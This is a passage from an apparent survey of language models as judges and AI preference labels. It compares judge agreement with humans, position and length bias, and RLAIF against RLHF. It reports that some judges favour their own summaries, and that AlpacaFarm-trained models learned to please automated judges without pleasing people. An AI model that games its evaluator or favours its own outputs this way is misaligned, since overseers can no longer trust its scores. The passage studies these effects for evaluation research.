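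GPT-4 scored 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 stayed close to 0.5 on both. The study had no human ratings of summary quality, so GPT-4's summaries may simply have been better. If two models judged the same pairs by quality alone, their scores would add up to 1, since one model's win is the other's loss. The sums were higher than 1, so the models must have shown some favouritism or disagreed about quality, but the sums do not show which model was at fault.

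A second experiment changed only the stated author of each summary, labeling them either correctly or with the two names swapped. The scores below measure preference for the summary the model actually wrote.

| Dataset and labels | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, correct labels | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| XSUM, swapped labels | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| CNN/DailyMail, correct labels | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
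| CNN/DailyMail, swapped labels | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Swapping the names reversed GPT-4's preference on XSUM. It had little effect on CNN/DailyMail, so something in the text must have driven the choice there. Judges normally see no names, so a judge would have to recognize its own work to favour it for being its own. GPT-4 could do this to some extent, with recognition scores of 0.67 and 0.75 on the two datasets.

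Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, to test whether recognizing its own writing makes a model prefer it. On the XSUM dataset, the model's recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its self-preference score rose from 0.58 to 0.90. The researchers call this initial evidence that recognition causes the preference.

A simpler explanation may be that training taught the model to pick the same summary whatever the question was, since both tasks ask it to answer "1" or "2". Another version of GPT-3.5, trained only to choose the summary with more vowels, had recognition and preference scores of 0.18 and 0.17 on CNN/DailyMail. These were almost as close to each other, although its training had nothing to do with authorship or quality. The researchers see such results as support for the general trend, but a model that had stopped distinguishing between the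 questions would also produce them.

Self-preference threatens leaderboards more directly than training data, because a leaderboard judge may compare its own responses with a competitor's. In training data, usually neither response is the judge's own, but the judge could still favour whichever sounds more like its own writing, as G-Eval had warned.

### Human raters and confident errors

Human judges have some of the same weaknesses. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of various sizes on ChatGPT's responses. About 70 crowd workers compared these models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

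Tests with known answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B's score fell from 20 to 15 after the imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT's response contained a list, plain LLaMA's did too 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model. The share of responses that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation model used ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list and a summary to explain the difference between two reinforcement learning methods, but its explanation was entirely wrong.

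The crowd workers did not rate answers to Natural Questions, so the fall in that score does not prove that they missed errors in the responses they saw. The score may also have fallen partly because the training was conversational, while the test's expected answers are only a few words long. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could replace human raters on some tasks, but might share their biases.

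In September 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reported a more direct test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed models to respond either authoritatively, as if the models knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Crowd workers who could not see these instructions marked the errors in the responses. Because the instructions might also change the actual number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

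The crowd workers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive responses than in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings from a separate group of workers, though better responses may simply have sounded more confident.

In another part of the study, one group of workers rated the overall quality of 900 responses, and another marked errors in them. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors had much less effect. A crowd worker can notice a refusal at a glance, but checking a fact takes effort. Hosking and colleagues' own annotations are not a perfect standard, but the researchers checked the facts more carefully than the workers did.

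### Whether a judge with human biases is reliable

A judge that shares these biases, such as a preference for confident prose, may predict which response users will prefer at first sight better than a judge that checks every fact. A group that replaces crowd workers with such a judge also loses little, because the crowd workers would have made many of the same mistakes.

Agreement with human votes is not a reliable check on quality. When a judge and a person both miss an error, the agreement rate counts it as a success, so collecting more human votes of the same kind will never reveal the problem. Few users would knowingly choose a confident false answer over a cautious true one, but a rater's click records a first impression, and training on those clicks teaches a model to make a good first impression.

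LLMBar gives some evidence that reward models can favor polish over following the instruction whether they are trained on human or AI labels. Zeng and colleagues tested two reward models from AlpacaFarm, one trained on human labels and one on AI-simulated labels. On the misleading pairs, the model trained on human labels gave the better response a higher score 38.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the other model. Both did worse than chance.

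The threshold explanation requires only that judges match the crowd workers they replaced. GPT-4 could meet that standard while accepting most of the wrong mathematical answers it was given. Groups that needed correct labels for mathematics or factual questions had good reason to keep using experts or answer keys.

### The same tests on models of 2026

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) repeated the order and padding tests on LLMBar with eight newer judges, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and four from the Chinese company MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32.0% of cases when the order of the responses changed, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. A measure of bias towards responses with added filler was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

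So stronger judges are less biased than weaker ones, but this does not show that position bias has shrunk since GPT-4. With the plain prompt of 2023, GPT-4 changed its verdict on only about 9% of the same pairs. The prompts differ, so the MiniMax models are not necessarily worse, but their results give no sign of progress. The results on padding look more encouraging, at least compared with those of GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which almost always preferred the answers padded with repeated lists. That comparison is also loose, because the filler was different.

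Accuracy on LLMBar has improved less than it first appears. The best judge in the new study, GLM-5.1, chose correctly on 90.0% of all pairs. GPT-4 scored about 76% with the plain prompt but 87% with the best one, and that 87% is within the new result's margin of error. Newer models may also have seen this public test set during training. Yang and colleagues did not test self-preference or the grading of mathematics, and their panel included no judges from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

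One study tested whether asking the same judge several times improves accuracy. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three verdicts is right 78% of the time. But a judge that wrongly prefers a polished response once will usually do so again. In repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on LLMBar, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94. At a correlation of 0.95, the study's formula gives the majority in this example an accuracy of 70%, the same as a single verdict. In the experiment, going from one verdict to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also gained less than they would have with independent errors.

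## Weak and strong judges compared: was there a threshold?

According to the threshold explanation, AI preference labels spread in 2023 because model judges had become reliable enough to replace a human rater. "Reliable enough" could mean better than a trivial rule, as good as one human rater, or good enough for a particular purpose. Models met these standards at different times, so the explanation depends on which standard mattered to developers.

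### Three standards for a judge

*AlpacaEval* tested a rule that always picks the longer response, regardless of content. The rule agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 62.2% of comparisons, while a single crowd worker agreed with the majority of the others on 65.7%. A coin toss would give 50%, so the rule covers almost four-fifths of the gap between chance and a single worker. ChatGPT scored 57.3%, which makes it a worse predictor of this crowd's choices than length alone. Taking the majority of four ChatGPT verdicts would have raised its score only to about 61%.

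Even so, ChatGPT's verdicts depended partly on content. When one response was clearly longer, it chose that one 59% of the time. A judge that picked the longer response at that rate but otherwise at random would agree with the crowd on only about 52% of comparisons (0.59 × 0.622 + 0.41 × 0.378).

The second standard, human parity, depends on which people the judge is compared with. A judge needs 65.7% agreement to match a crowd worker on AlpacaEval, but two experts agreed with each other on 95% of LLMBar's misleading pairs, and GPT-4 fell well short of that. Parity is also easiest to reach where people barely agree with one another, and there it is the weakest evidence of quality.

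Whether a judge is good enough depends on how developers use its verdicts. ChatGPT did worse than the length rule on single comparisons but better at ranking nine models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking, compared with 0.27 for the rule, which is a large gap even for only nine models. The rule's mistakes always favour the same long-winded models, whereas ChatGPT's partly cancel out.

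AlpacaEval's developers applied this looser standard themselves. Their documentation recommends ChatGPT as a judge for users on a tight budget, although it scores below the length rule in their own table. They suggest approximate limits for a judge's ranking correlation, inconsistency and preference for length, but no minimum for its agreement with people. An earlier version of AlpacaEval offered a leaderboard judged by ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was "cheap and available for everyone", and another judged by Claude, which was free for academics.

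### Judges of different strength in the same studies

Agreement rates from different studies are not comparable, but several studies tested more than one judge on the same material. Some of them used chat responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as judges of Reddit summaries. G-Eval also used a third benchmark, QAGS, in which people had rated whether news summaries were factually consistent with the articles.

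The table gives Spearman correlations for the first three tests and agreement with people for the rest.

| Test | Weaker judges | Strongest judge | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summary quality) | GPT-3.5 0.401, UniEval 0.474 | GPT-4 0.514 | Not measured |
| QAGS (factual consistency) | GPT-3.5 0.461, UniEval 0.575 | GPT-4 0.611 | Not measured |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue replies) | UniEval 0.417, GPT-3.5 0.585 | GPT-4 0.588 | Not measured |
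| Chatbot Arena, with ties | Claude 53%, GPT-3.5 54% | GPT-4 64% | Not measured |
| Chatbot Arena, without ties | GPT-3.5 83%, Claude 84% | GPT-4 87% | Not measured |
| AlpacaEval | ChatGPT 57.3%, longer response 62.2%, text-davinci-003 64.1%, Claude 65.3% | GPT-4 69.2% | 65.7% |
| Reddit summaries | PaLM 2 XS 62.7%, PaLM 2 S 73.8% | PaLM 2 L 78.0% | 73–77% |

GPT-3.5 refers to text-davinci-003 in G-Eval but to the model behind ChatGPT in the Chatbot Arena study.

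OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022, more than three months before GPT-4. As a judge on AlpacaEval, it scored 1.6 percentage points below a crowd worker, well within the margin of error. So OpenAI was already selling a model in 2022 that could predict a crowd worker's choices about as well as another crowd worker could.

There are two reasons to treat this measurement with caution. First, the AlpacaEval team wrote its prompts in 2023, and someone using text-davinci-003 in 2022 might have used a worse prompt. Second, text-davinci-003 had written one of the two responses in every comparison, so any bias towards its own text would have affected its verdicts. Developers in 2022 also didn't have this measurement, so they would have had to try the model as a judge and check the results themselves.

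GPT-4's 69.2% also overstates its lead over the other models, because the developers had tuned its prompt. With essentially the same prompt as the others, GPT-4 scored 66.9%, which is 1.6 points above Claude and 2.8 above text-davinci-003. The tuned prompt added another 2.3 points, almost as much as replacing text-davinci-003 with GPT-4.

### What GPT-4 added on Chatbot Arena

In the two Chatbot Arena rows, GPT-4 led the other judges by at least ten percentage points when ties were included, but by only three or four when they were excluded. Zheng and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4's clearer verdicts. The weaker judges gave inconsistent verdicts more often when the order of the responses changed, and each inconsistency counted as a tie.

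Their published figures make it possible to separate the outcomes.

| Judge | Same winner as the visitor | Opposite winner | Judge, visitor or both gave no winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 9% | 49% |
| Claude | 40% | 8% | 52% |

The three judges were about equally likely to choose the response that the visitor had rejected, but GPT-4 differed from the other two in how often it gave a usable verdict. The visitors' votes were nearly the same for each judge, so the differences in the last column come from the judges.

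The 83% and 84% agreement rates overstate how well the weaker judges did, because they leave out the comparisons on which those judges contradicted themselves, and these were probably harder. GPT-4 and the visitor both picked a winner in 1,944 comparisons, while GPT-3.5 and the visitor did in 1,567. If GPT-3.5's comparisons were all among GPT-4's, and a coin toss had decided the other 377, GPT-3.5 would have agreed with the visitors on about 77% of the 1,944, ten points less than GPT-4. The same calculation gives Claude 76%.

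All three judges give labels of similar quality if the developer discards contradictory verdicts, though fewer labels remain from GPT-3.5 and Claude. If the developer runs the judge only once per pair, more of the weaker judges' labels depend on the order of the responses.

AlpacaEval's figures for bias (how far a judge's preferences depart from the crowd's) and variance (how inconsistent its verdicts are) point the same way.

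| Judge, with a shared prompt | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 33.8% | 22.7% |
| Claude | 32.4% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 14.6% |

GPT-4's variance was eight percentage points lower than text-davinci-003's, but its bias was only two points lower. GPT-4 judged more consistently, but its preferences were hardly closer to the crowd's. The tuned prompt lowered GPT-4's bias further, to 28.4%, and left its variance unchanged.

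### Tasks on which a stronger judge helped

GPT-4's advantage over text-davinci-003 in the G-Eval study depended on the task. On SummEval and QAGS, GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was 0.11 to 0.15 higher. On Topical-Chat the averages were almost equal, and text-davinci-003 was the better judge of two of the four qualities. For how engaging a reply was, its correlation with human ratings was 0.691, compared with 0.631 for GPT-4.

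Liu and colleagues suggest that Topical-Chat was a relatively easy benchmark for language models, whereas checking factual consistency depends on a model's capacity. The QAGS results support this. Half of QAGS consists of XSum summaries, which rephrase the article heavily instead of copying its sentences. On these, the Pearson correlation with human judgments was 0.211 for text-davinci-003 and 0.558 for GPT-4. Recognizing a lively reply is easier than noticing that a reworded sentence contradicts the article, which requires understanding both texts.

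GPT-4 may not have been the first usable automatic evaluator. UniEval, a small trained evaluator from 2022, beat text-davinci-003 on SummEval and QAGS and trailed GPT-4 by only about 0.04 on each. Its Spearman correlation on Topical-Chat was low, but this may understate its performance, since its Pearson correlation there was 0.552, close to GPT-4's 0.575. GPT-4's practical advantage was its flexibility. UniEval was built to rate summaries and dialogue, and nobody had shown that it could choose between two chatbots' answers to a coding question.

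### Model size

The PaLM 2 comparison comes closest to a controlled test of scale because the three judges belong to one model family. Agreement with people was 62.7% for the smallest judge, 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. Lee and colleagues showed each judge every pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results. They report that smaller models had more position bias, which may explain part of the difference, although averaging should remove some of its effect.

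The largest model appears to exceed the human agreement rate of 73% to 77%, but the two figures come from different sets of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the human range on the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues tested their judges only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, and people would presumably agree more often on those too. The judge may have matched a person, but we can't tell from this comparison.

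Lee and colleagues compared model sizes only on summaries. For chat, they tested only the largest model. With the best prompt for each task, it agreed with people on 69.1% of comparisons for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

Two studies examined the effect of model size before developers widely used GPT-4 as a judge. In one of them, *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai and colleagues had models of increasing size choose the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses in 438 comparisons. Larger models were more accurate, and step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy further. Bai and colleagues predicted from this trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would compete with reward models trained on human labels. By then, Anthropic was already training on AI labels for harmlessness.

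Kocmi and Federmann found something more like a threshold. GEMBA, their method for scoring translations, worked only with GPT-3.5 and larger models. Below some level of ability, a model may be unable to follow the scoring instructions at all. But this threshold is below GPT-4, and OpenAI's customers could use models above it in 2022.

In a more recent audit, which also tested newer judges for bias, Yang and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets.

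| Dataset | Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| PandaLM (general instructions) | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers) | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

A model almost nineteen times as large did much better on LLMBar, somewhat better on Chatbot Arena and no better on the other two datasets. Yang and colleagues tested whether neighbouring model sizes differed significantly on the three pairwise datasets, correcting for the number of tests. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was significant, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Successive versions of the MiniMax models differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

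The best judge's 74.2% on Chatbot Arena is not comparable with GPT-4's 87% from 2023, because the newer figure includes inconsistent verdicts.

Yang and colleagues also tried to improve weak judges by having them debate strong ones over LLMBar pairs. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 89.7% accuracy after debating GLM-5.1, about the same as GLM-5.1 alone. The cause of the gain is unclear, because the program substituted a default or earlier verdict whenever it could not parse an answer, and did not record how often this happened.

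### A step or a slope

The best evidence of a jump at GPT-4 comes from Chatbot Arena, where its agreement with visitors was ten points higher than GPT-3.5's with ties included, while GPT-3.5 and Claude were nearly equal. GPT-4 was also the first general model to beat UniEval on SummEval and QAGS. With its tuned prompt, it was the only early judge on AlpacaEval to outscore a crowd worker by more than a point or two.

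Yet most of the comparisons suggest that judging improved gradually. On AlpacaEval, with a shared prompt, text-davinci-003, Claude and GPT-4 scored 64.1%, 65.3% and 66.9%, and the crowd worker fell in the middle of this range. Among the PaLM 2 models, the largest gain came between the two smaller ones, and the middle model was already within the human range. Anthropic's results also improved with model size. Three or four models per study are too few to establish the exact shape of a curve, particularly when they come from different companies and differ in training as well as size, but the comparisons show no sign of a sudden jump from useless to human-level judging at GPT-4.

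Gradual improvement eventually crosses any fixed threshold, so the fact that judges passed human parity in 2023 does not show an abrupt change. The date also depends on the threshold chosen. Text-davinci-003 agreed with crowd workers more often than the length rule did, and almost as often as a single worker did. GPT-4 agreed with them more often than a single worker did and matched graduate students on a mixed set of responses, but it did not match experts on misleading pairs.

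The figures therefore better fit a modest version of the threshold explanation, in which GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts often enough that developers could use it with little checking or filtering. The stronger version, in which GPT-4 suddenly made AI labels possible, is hard to defend. For anyone producing thousands of labels, GPT-4 improved convenience and cost as well as accuracy. The few months between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 are too short to rule out, by themselves, that developers were waiting for reliability, because they needed time to discover what the older model could do.

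### The alternative annotator test

The 2023 studies assessed human parity by comparing two percentages. Calderon and colleagues (2025) proposed a formal four-step method, the alternative annotator test, which tests whether a judge could replace one member of a group of human raters.

1. The researcher sets aside one person's ratings.
2. For each text, the researcher checks whether the judge's rating or that person's is closer to the ratings of the remaining people.
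3. A statistical test determines whether the judge does at least nearly as well as the person.
4. The researcher repeats this for every person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

For person $j$, let $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$ be the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close to the others as the person is, and $\rho_j^{\text{human}}$ the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. The judge succeeds against that person if the data show convincingly that

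$$\rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows the judge to be somewhat worse than the person because the judge is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest larger margins where human raters are more expensive, such as 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.20 for experts. Whether a judge is acceptable therefore depends partly on what the human raters cost, which makes it harder to distinguish human parity from being good enough for the purpose.

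Passing the test takes a lot of data. Suppose the judge is closer to the other raters on 45 of 100 texts, the person is closer on 50, and they are equally close on five. Counting ties for both, the shares are 0.50 and 0.55, so the judge is well within a margin of 0.15. But with 100 texts the difference between the shares has a standard error of about 0.1, so the result could easily be luck. It would take roughly 260 texts to show that the judge is within the margin at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 texts, the judge would have to be closer about 20 percentage points more often than the person to pass, so failing on a small sample is weak evidence against the judge.

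Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, applied the test to six judges that graded solutions to German law exams. They selected 45 solutions: 15 by people working without AI, 15 by people who could use it, and 15 by language models alone. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who had written it. The highest and lowest of the three grades differed by an average of 23.9 points on a 100-point scale.

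The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the three reviewers' average grade by a mean of 10.8 points. If the grades roughly followed a bell curve with the same spread for every solution, a fourth human reviewer would have differed from that average by about 13 points. So the judge was probably as close to the reviewers, on average, as another reviewer would have been.

The formal test was less conclusive. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded against three of the five reviewers and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded against two, one short of passing, and judges from DeepSeek and Qwen succeeded against one at most. Nagl and colleagues had only 7 to 21 solutions per reviewer, while Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate had a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95%, and Nagl and colleagues call the two passes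 a promising direction, not an established result.

On solutions by language models, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against none of the reviewers, and the other judges' results fell too. The smaller number of these solutions made success harder, but it cannot fully explain the drop, because the correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's grades and the reviewers' average also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64. Preference labels normally compare model-written responses, so a judge that succeeds on human-written text may still be a poor substitute for a person in labelling training data.

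Yang and colleagues also compared their judges with people. Even in 2026, whether the best judge did as well as a person depended on the dataset. On PandaLM, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 with the human annotators, well below the 0.920 that people reached with one another. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge's kappa was 0.620, slightly above the human figure of 0.562.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

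In 2023, model judges already agreed with each other more than with people. On Chatbot Arena, excluding ties, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of comparisons and with the site's users on 83% to 87%. If GPT-3.5's and Claude's disagreements with users had been independent, the two models would have agreed with each other on only about 72% of comparisons (0.83 × 0.84 + 0.17 × 0.16).

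That gap does not show that the judges shared a bias. Some visitors vote carelessly or have unusual tastes, and good judges would all disagree with those votes. The filter for consistent verdicts also leaves mainly easy pairs. With only one vote per conversation, the data cannot separate careless voting from a shared bias.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the study of European Court of Human Rights decisions, the model judges agreed with one another far more than the three law students did about how comprehensive an analysis was. The students' agreement score was low even though they were within one point of each other 87% of the time. This is partly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement. Such a narrow range of ratings also tends to lower correlations with them.

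Conciseness was an exception to the judges' stronger agreement with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha on it was 0.08, compared with 0.11 for the students, because one judge was lenient and another strict. The judges and the students still ranked the three tested prompts in the same order.

A judge can also be consistent with itself and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine people, and LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points too high.

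The nine people's scores in this study agreed unusually closely, correlating with one another at 0.967 on average, whereas the correlations between raters in HELM Instruct ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. The responses or the rating process may have differed from ordinary chat evaluation in a way that made agreement easy, so the size of the gap between judges and people may not carry over to other tests. The study still shows that repeating a question to the same judge cannot reveal that the judge is consistently too generous. Tiwari did not test stronger judges on these responses, so the study does not show whether a larger model would have closed the gap.

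## Training on a judge's labels instead of human ones

Agreement with people is only indirect evidence that a judge's labels make good training data. Labels from two judges that disagree with people equally often can still produce very different models, because a reward model fits one scoring function to all the labels at once. Random errors largely cancel out, but the reward model learns errors that follow a pattern.

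The Bradley–Terry formula shows how random errors differ from bias in a judge's labels. Suppose people choose response A over response B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 between the two scores. If a judge has the same preferences but a quarter of its labels flip at random, A wins 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.62. A is still ahead, so with enough labels the reward model will rank the two correctly. Another judge might make no random errors but choose B 60% of the time because B is longer. More labels from that judge would only make the reward model more likely to rank B above A.

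Researchers can directly test whether a judge's labels can replace human ones by having people and the judge label the same pairs of responses. They then train two copies of a model in the same way, one on each set of labels, and have people compare the copies' responses.

### Google's comparison on summaries and dialogue

Lee and colleagues at Google posted the results of such a test in September 2023 and presented them at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. The test covered three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. The human labels came from data that OpenAI and Anthropic had already released. OpenAI's data had about 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's had more than 40,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three judges in the study, labelled the same pairs, and the model being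 trained was the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

For summaries, the procedure had five steps.

1. The prompt defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, shows a post with two summaries, and asks the labeller to explain which summary is better.
2. The researchers add the explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read off the probabilities that the labeller continues with 1 or 2.
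3. They repeat this with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results. The label is therefore a pair of probabilities, such as 60% and 40%, and preserves the labeller's doubt.
4. They train one reward model on these labels and another on the human labels.
5. They train one copy of the small model against each reward model with reinforcement learning.

The dialogue prompts were shorter. For harmlessness, the prompt contained two worked examples instead of a request for an explanation.

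The baseline was the small model before reinforcement learning. Three human evaluators ranked each set of summaries or helpful replies from the different models, with no ties allowed. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the first model to the second, before and after a statistical correction for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, corrected |
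|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

AI and human labels worked about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. More than half of the gain on summaries came from their greater length. Both trained models wrote summaries averaging just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline.

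The AI labels did better on harmlessness. Evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the baseline. However, they judged these responses only for harm, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

On all three tasks, the reward model trained on human labels predicted unseen human choices better than the one trained on AI labels. Its accuracy was 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. Yet training with human labels led to more harmful replies and no better summaries. Lee and colleagues conclude that the final model has to be tested with people, since a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its usefulness.

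The tie between human and AI labels needs two qualifications. A language model helped choose which saved version of each trained model the evaluators would see, so even the models trained on human labels depended partly on an AI judge. The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, on which neither kind of label led to a meaningful improvement after the length correction. A tie can therefore also mean that training on a dataset helps little with either kind of label.

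### A weak labeller that still helped

For summaries, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, which was no larger than the model being trained. Although this labeller agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, evaluators still preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large labeller was used. The difference was not significant (p = 0.07), and after the length correction both figures were 59%.

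This fits poorly with the threshold explanation, because the small labeller was clearly worse than a person but its labels produced most, and perhaps all, of the measured benefit.

Averaging over both orders may explain how such a weak labeller could be useful. PaLM 2 XS chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, almost always the second, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 L. Suppose PaLM 2 XS gives the second summary a probability of 90% when A is second and 80% when B is second. A's average is then (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55%, so the label leans slightly towards A instead of recording a confident choice based on position. A reward model can combine thousands of these slight preferences. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels predicted 66.4% of unseen human choices, compared with 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS itself, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

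The small model worked even better when its scores served directly as rewards, without preference labels or a reward model. It scored each new response from 1 to 10 during training, using a probability-weighted average like G-Eval's. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to summaries from the model trained on the small model's preference labels 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the scoring model was identical to the model before training, and evaluators still preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

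A defender of the threshold explanation can reply that Lee and colleagues varied the labeller's size only for summaries. The baseline was also weak, since it was a small model trained to imitate Reddit users' own summaries, and a model could do well against it just by writing longer ones. The study also does not report a direct comparison between the model trained on the large labeller's labels and the one trained on the small labeller's.

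Another of its experiments suggests that such a comparison might have shown a larger difference. The researchers trained two models on labels from PaLM 2 L, one set made with a simple prompt and the other with a detailed one. The simple prompt's labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and the model trained on them beat the baseline 63% of the time. For the detailed prompt, the figures were 78.0% and 67%. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts from those win rates that the model with the better labels would win 54% of direct comparisons. It won 59%, or 55% after the length correction. Better labels seemed to help, although the study has only one such pair of models. The detailed prompt produced a 71% win rate in the main experiment, so a difference of three or four points between evaluations may mean little.

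The agreement test used only pairs with a confident human rater, but this is a weaker objection because the reward models' training data had no such restriction. The small labeller probably agreed with people less than 62.7% of the time on typical pairs, which makes its success more surprising. Better labels may well have produced better summaries, but a labeller's labels could be worth using even if it did not match a human rater.

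### AlpacaFarm's transfer test

Dubois and colleagues had published a less favourable result in May 2023. They tested whether people would like the responses of a model trained on labels from their simulator, AlpacaFarm. A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 10,000 example responses, wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowd workers or language models labelled the pairs. Crowd workers then compared the trained models' responses with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

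| Training | Human win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Best of 16 responses, chosen by a reward model trained on human labels | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on the simulator's noisy labels | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate by six points, and training on human labels raised it by eleven. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point gap is about twice its standard error and could be chance, but probably is not. GPT-4 had agreed with the crowd's majority about as often as another crowd worker did, so a judge can match people's agreement rate and still provide less useful labels.

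In AlpacaFarm, the crowd workers who evaluated the models came from the same small pool that had supplied the human labels. A model trained on their choices could learn their tastes, including their liking for long responses, and then score higher when they judged it. In Google's study, the human labels came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier projects. This may be one reason why human labels beat AI labels in AlpacaFarm but only tied with them in Google's study. The tasks, models and labelling prompts also differed, so the two studies do not isolate the cause.

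The noisy labels, a quarter of which the simulator had flipped at random, brought no improvement. Random errors cancel out only if there are enough labels. A judge that agrees with people 65% of the time is 15 points better than a coin toss, and flipping a quarter of its labels halves that advantage. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so 10,000 labels with a quarter flipped are about as useful as 2,500 with none flipped. Google's researchers had about nine times as many comparisons of summaries, which may have helped their weak labeller.

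An evaluation by AI judges alone would have missed this failure. Reinforcement learning on the noisy labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when the simulator's own judges evaluated the models, but crowd workers saw no improvement. The model had learned to produce responses that the simulator's judges preferred.

### Better labels or better demonstrations?

Even when training on a strong model's labels produces a real improvement, labeling may not have been the best use of that model. Developers could instead have had it write example responses and trained their own model to imitate them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. It noted that popular open projects took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and preference labels from the stronger GPT-4, so the gain credited to AI feedback could have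 come from using a stronger model for the labels than for the demonstrations.

The researchers trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, on the same ShareGPT instructions. To train with AI feedback, they first had each model imitate GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the instructions. For each remaining instruction, GPT-4 compared a GPT-3.5 response with one from the model itself, and the researchers trained the model on these labels with DPO. For comparison, they trained each base model only to imitate GPT-4's responses to all the instructions.

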